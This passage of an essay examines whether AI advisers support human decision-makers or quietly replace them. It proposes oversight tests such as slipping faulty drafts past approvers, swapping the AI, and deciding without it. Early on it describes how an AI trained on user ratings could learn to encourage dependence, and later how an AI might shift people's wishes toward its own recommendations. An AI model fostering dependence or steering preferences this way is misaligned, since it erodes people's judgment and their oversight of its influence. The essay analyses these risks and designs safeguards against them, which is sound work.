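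In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the rest. An AI trained to earn good ratings could therefore learn to encourage dependence without anyone intending it. Conversations with these risks also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

Supporters are also supposed to help people manage with less support later. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests part of this by giving assistants a question from a student who asks for guidance rather than the answer. An assistant scores well if it helps the student work through the problem without revealing the answer. This measures whether an AI can teach when asked, but people in a hurry rarely ask. A supporter who took the committee's condition seriously would sometimes offer to show Daniel how to check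 the rent himself.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues published a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's own accounts and cannot show that AI weakened anyone's skills. Some people may have checked the AI's work less because they had rarely found mistakes in it.

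### When people approve whatever the AI advises

Suppose ministers whose governments share a river chose their AI and can switch it off, but have signed two hundred of its drafts in a row without reading them. A critic would say that the AI is deciding how to divide the water.

The critic is right about these ministers, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If 95 of every 100 drafts are sound, ministers who check each one carefully will approve about 95, and ministers who never read them will approve 100. Those rates look similar from outside. Auditors could tell the two groups apart by slipping in ten faulty drafts, such as one that halves a town's drinking water by mistake, and withdrawing them before they take effect. The careful ministers might catch eight, and the others would catch none. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of harmless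 bags.

How often people reject advice means little unless we know how difficult or risky it is for them to reject it. The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from the assistant they preferred, but ignoring a line of code takes no effort. A patient who refuses one treatment in ten may be exercising more judgment. It also matters which advice people reject, since ministers who correct the punctuation in every draft but never change the water shares don't control how the water is divided.

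A better sign is whether the decision changes when people's wishes do. If voters who used to care most about cheap water now want to save the valley's orchards, the shares should change, unless the drought leaves only one workable division. Researchers could test this before an AI is used by keeping the facts the same and changing the stated values, as Basu did. They could also replace the AI with another one for a month. If the second AI's advice leads to very different agreements although nobody's wishes have changed, the ministers have been adopting the first AI's priorities along with its forecasts.

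The AI may have influenced people's wishes as well, like the carer who kept asking "are you really sure?" To detect this, people could write down what they want before they hear advice. If they later change their minds, that isn't a concern as long as they can name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If they almost always move towards the AI's recommendation and can't say why, they are probably deferring to it.

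As a test, the ministers could also make some decisions, perhaps one in twenty, without the AI. They need not do as well as they do with its help, since support is meant to make a difference. But they should be able to describe the main trade-off, agree on a workable division of the water and defend it to the people who lose some. If they could do this five years ago and no longer can, the AI has probably made them dependent. This test would be unfair to Jack, the oncologist with early memory loss, because his ability to manage alone will decline however well his friends support him.

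Some decisions may fail all of these tests because nobody can understand them even with the best available help. A treaty on controlling superintelligent AI might be one. The AI would then be a substitute decision-maker, whoever signed the treaty. It would be safer for a government to admit this, because a government that called the AI's role support would see no need for precautions. Once it admitted the substitution, it could limit the AI's authority to that treaty, set a date for that authority to end, and appoint someone independent to review what the AI had done.
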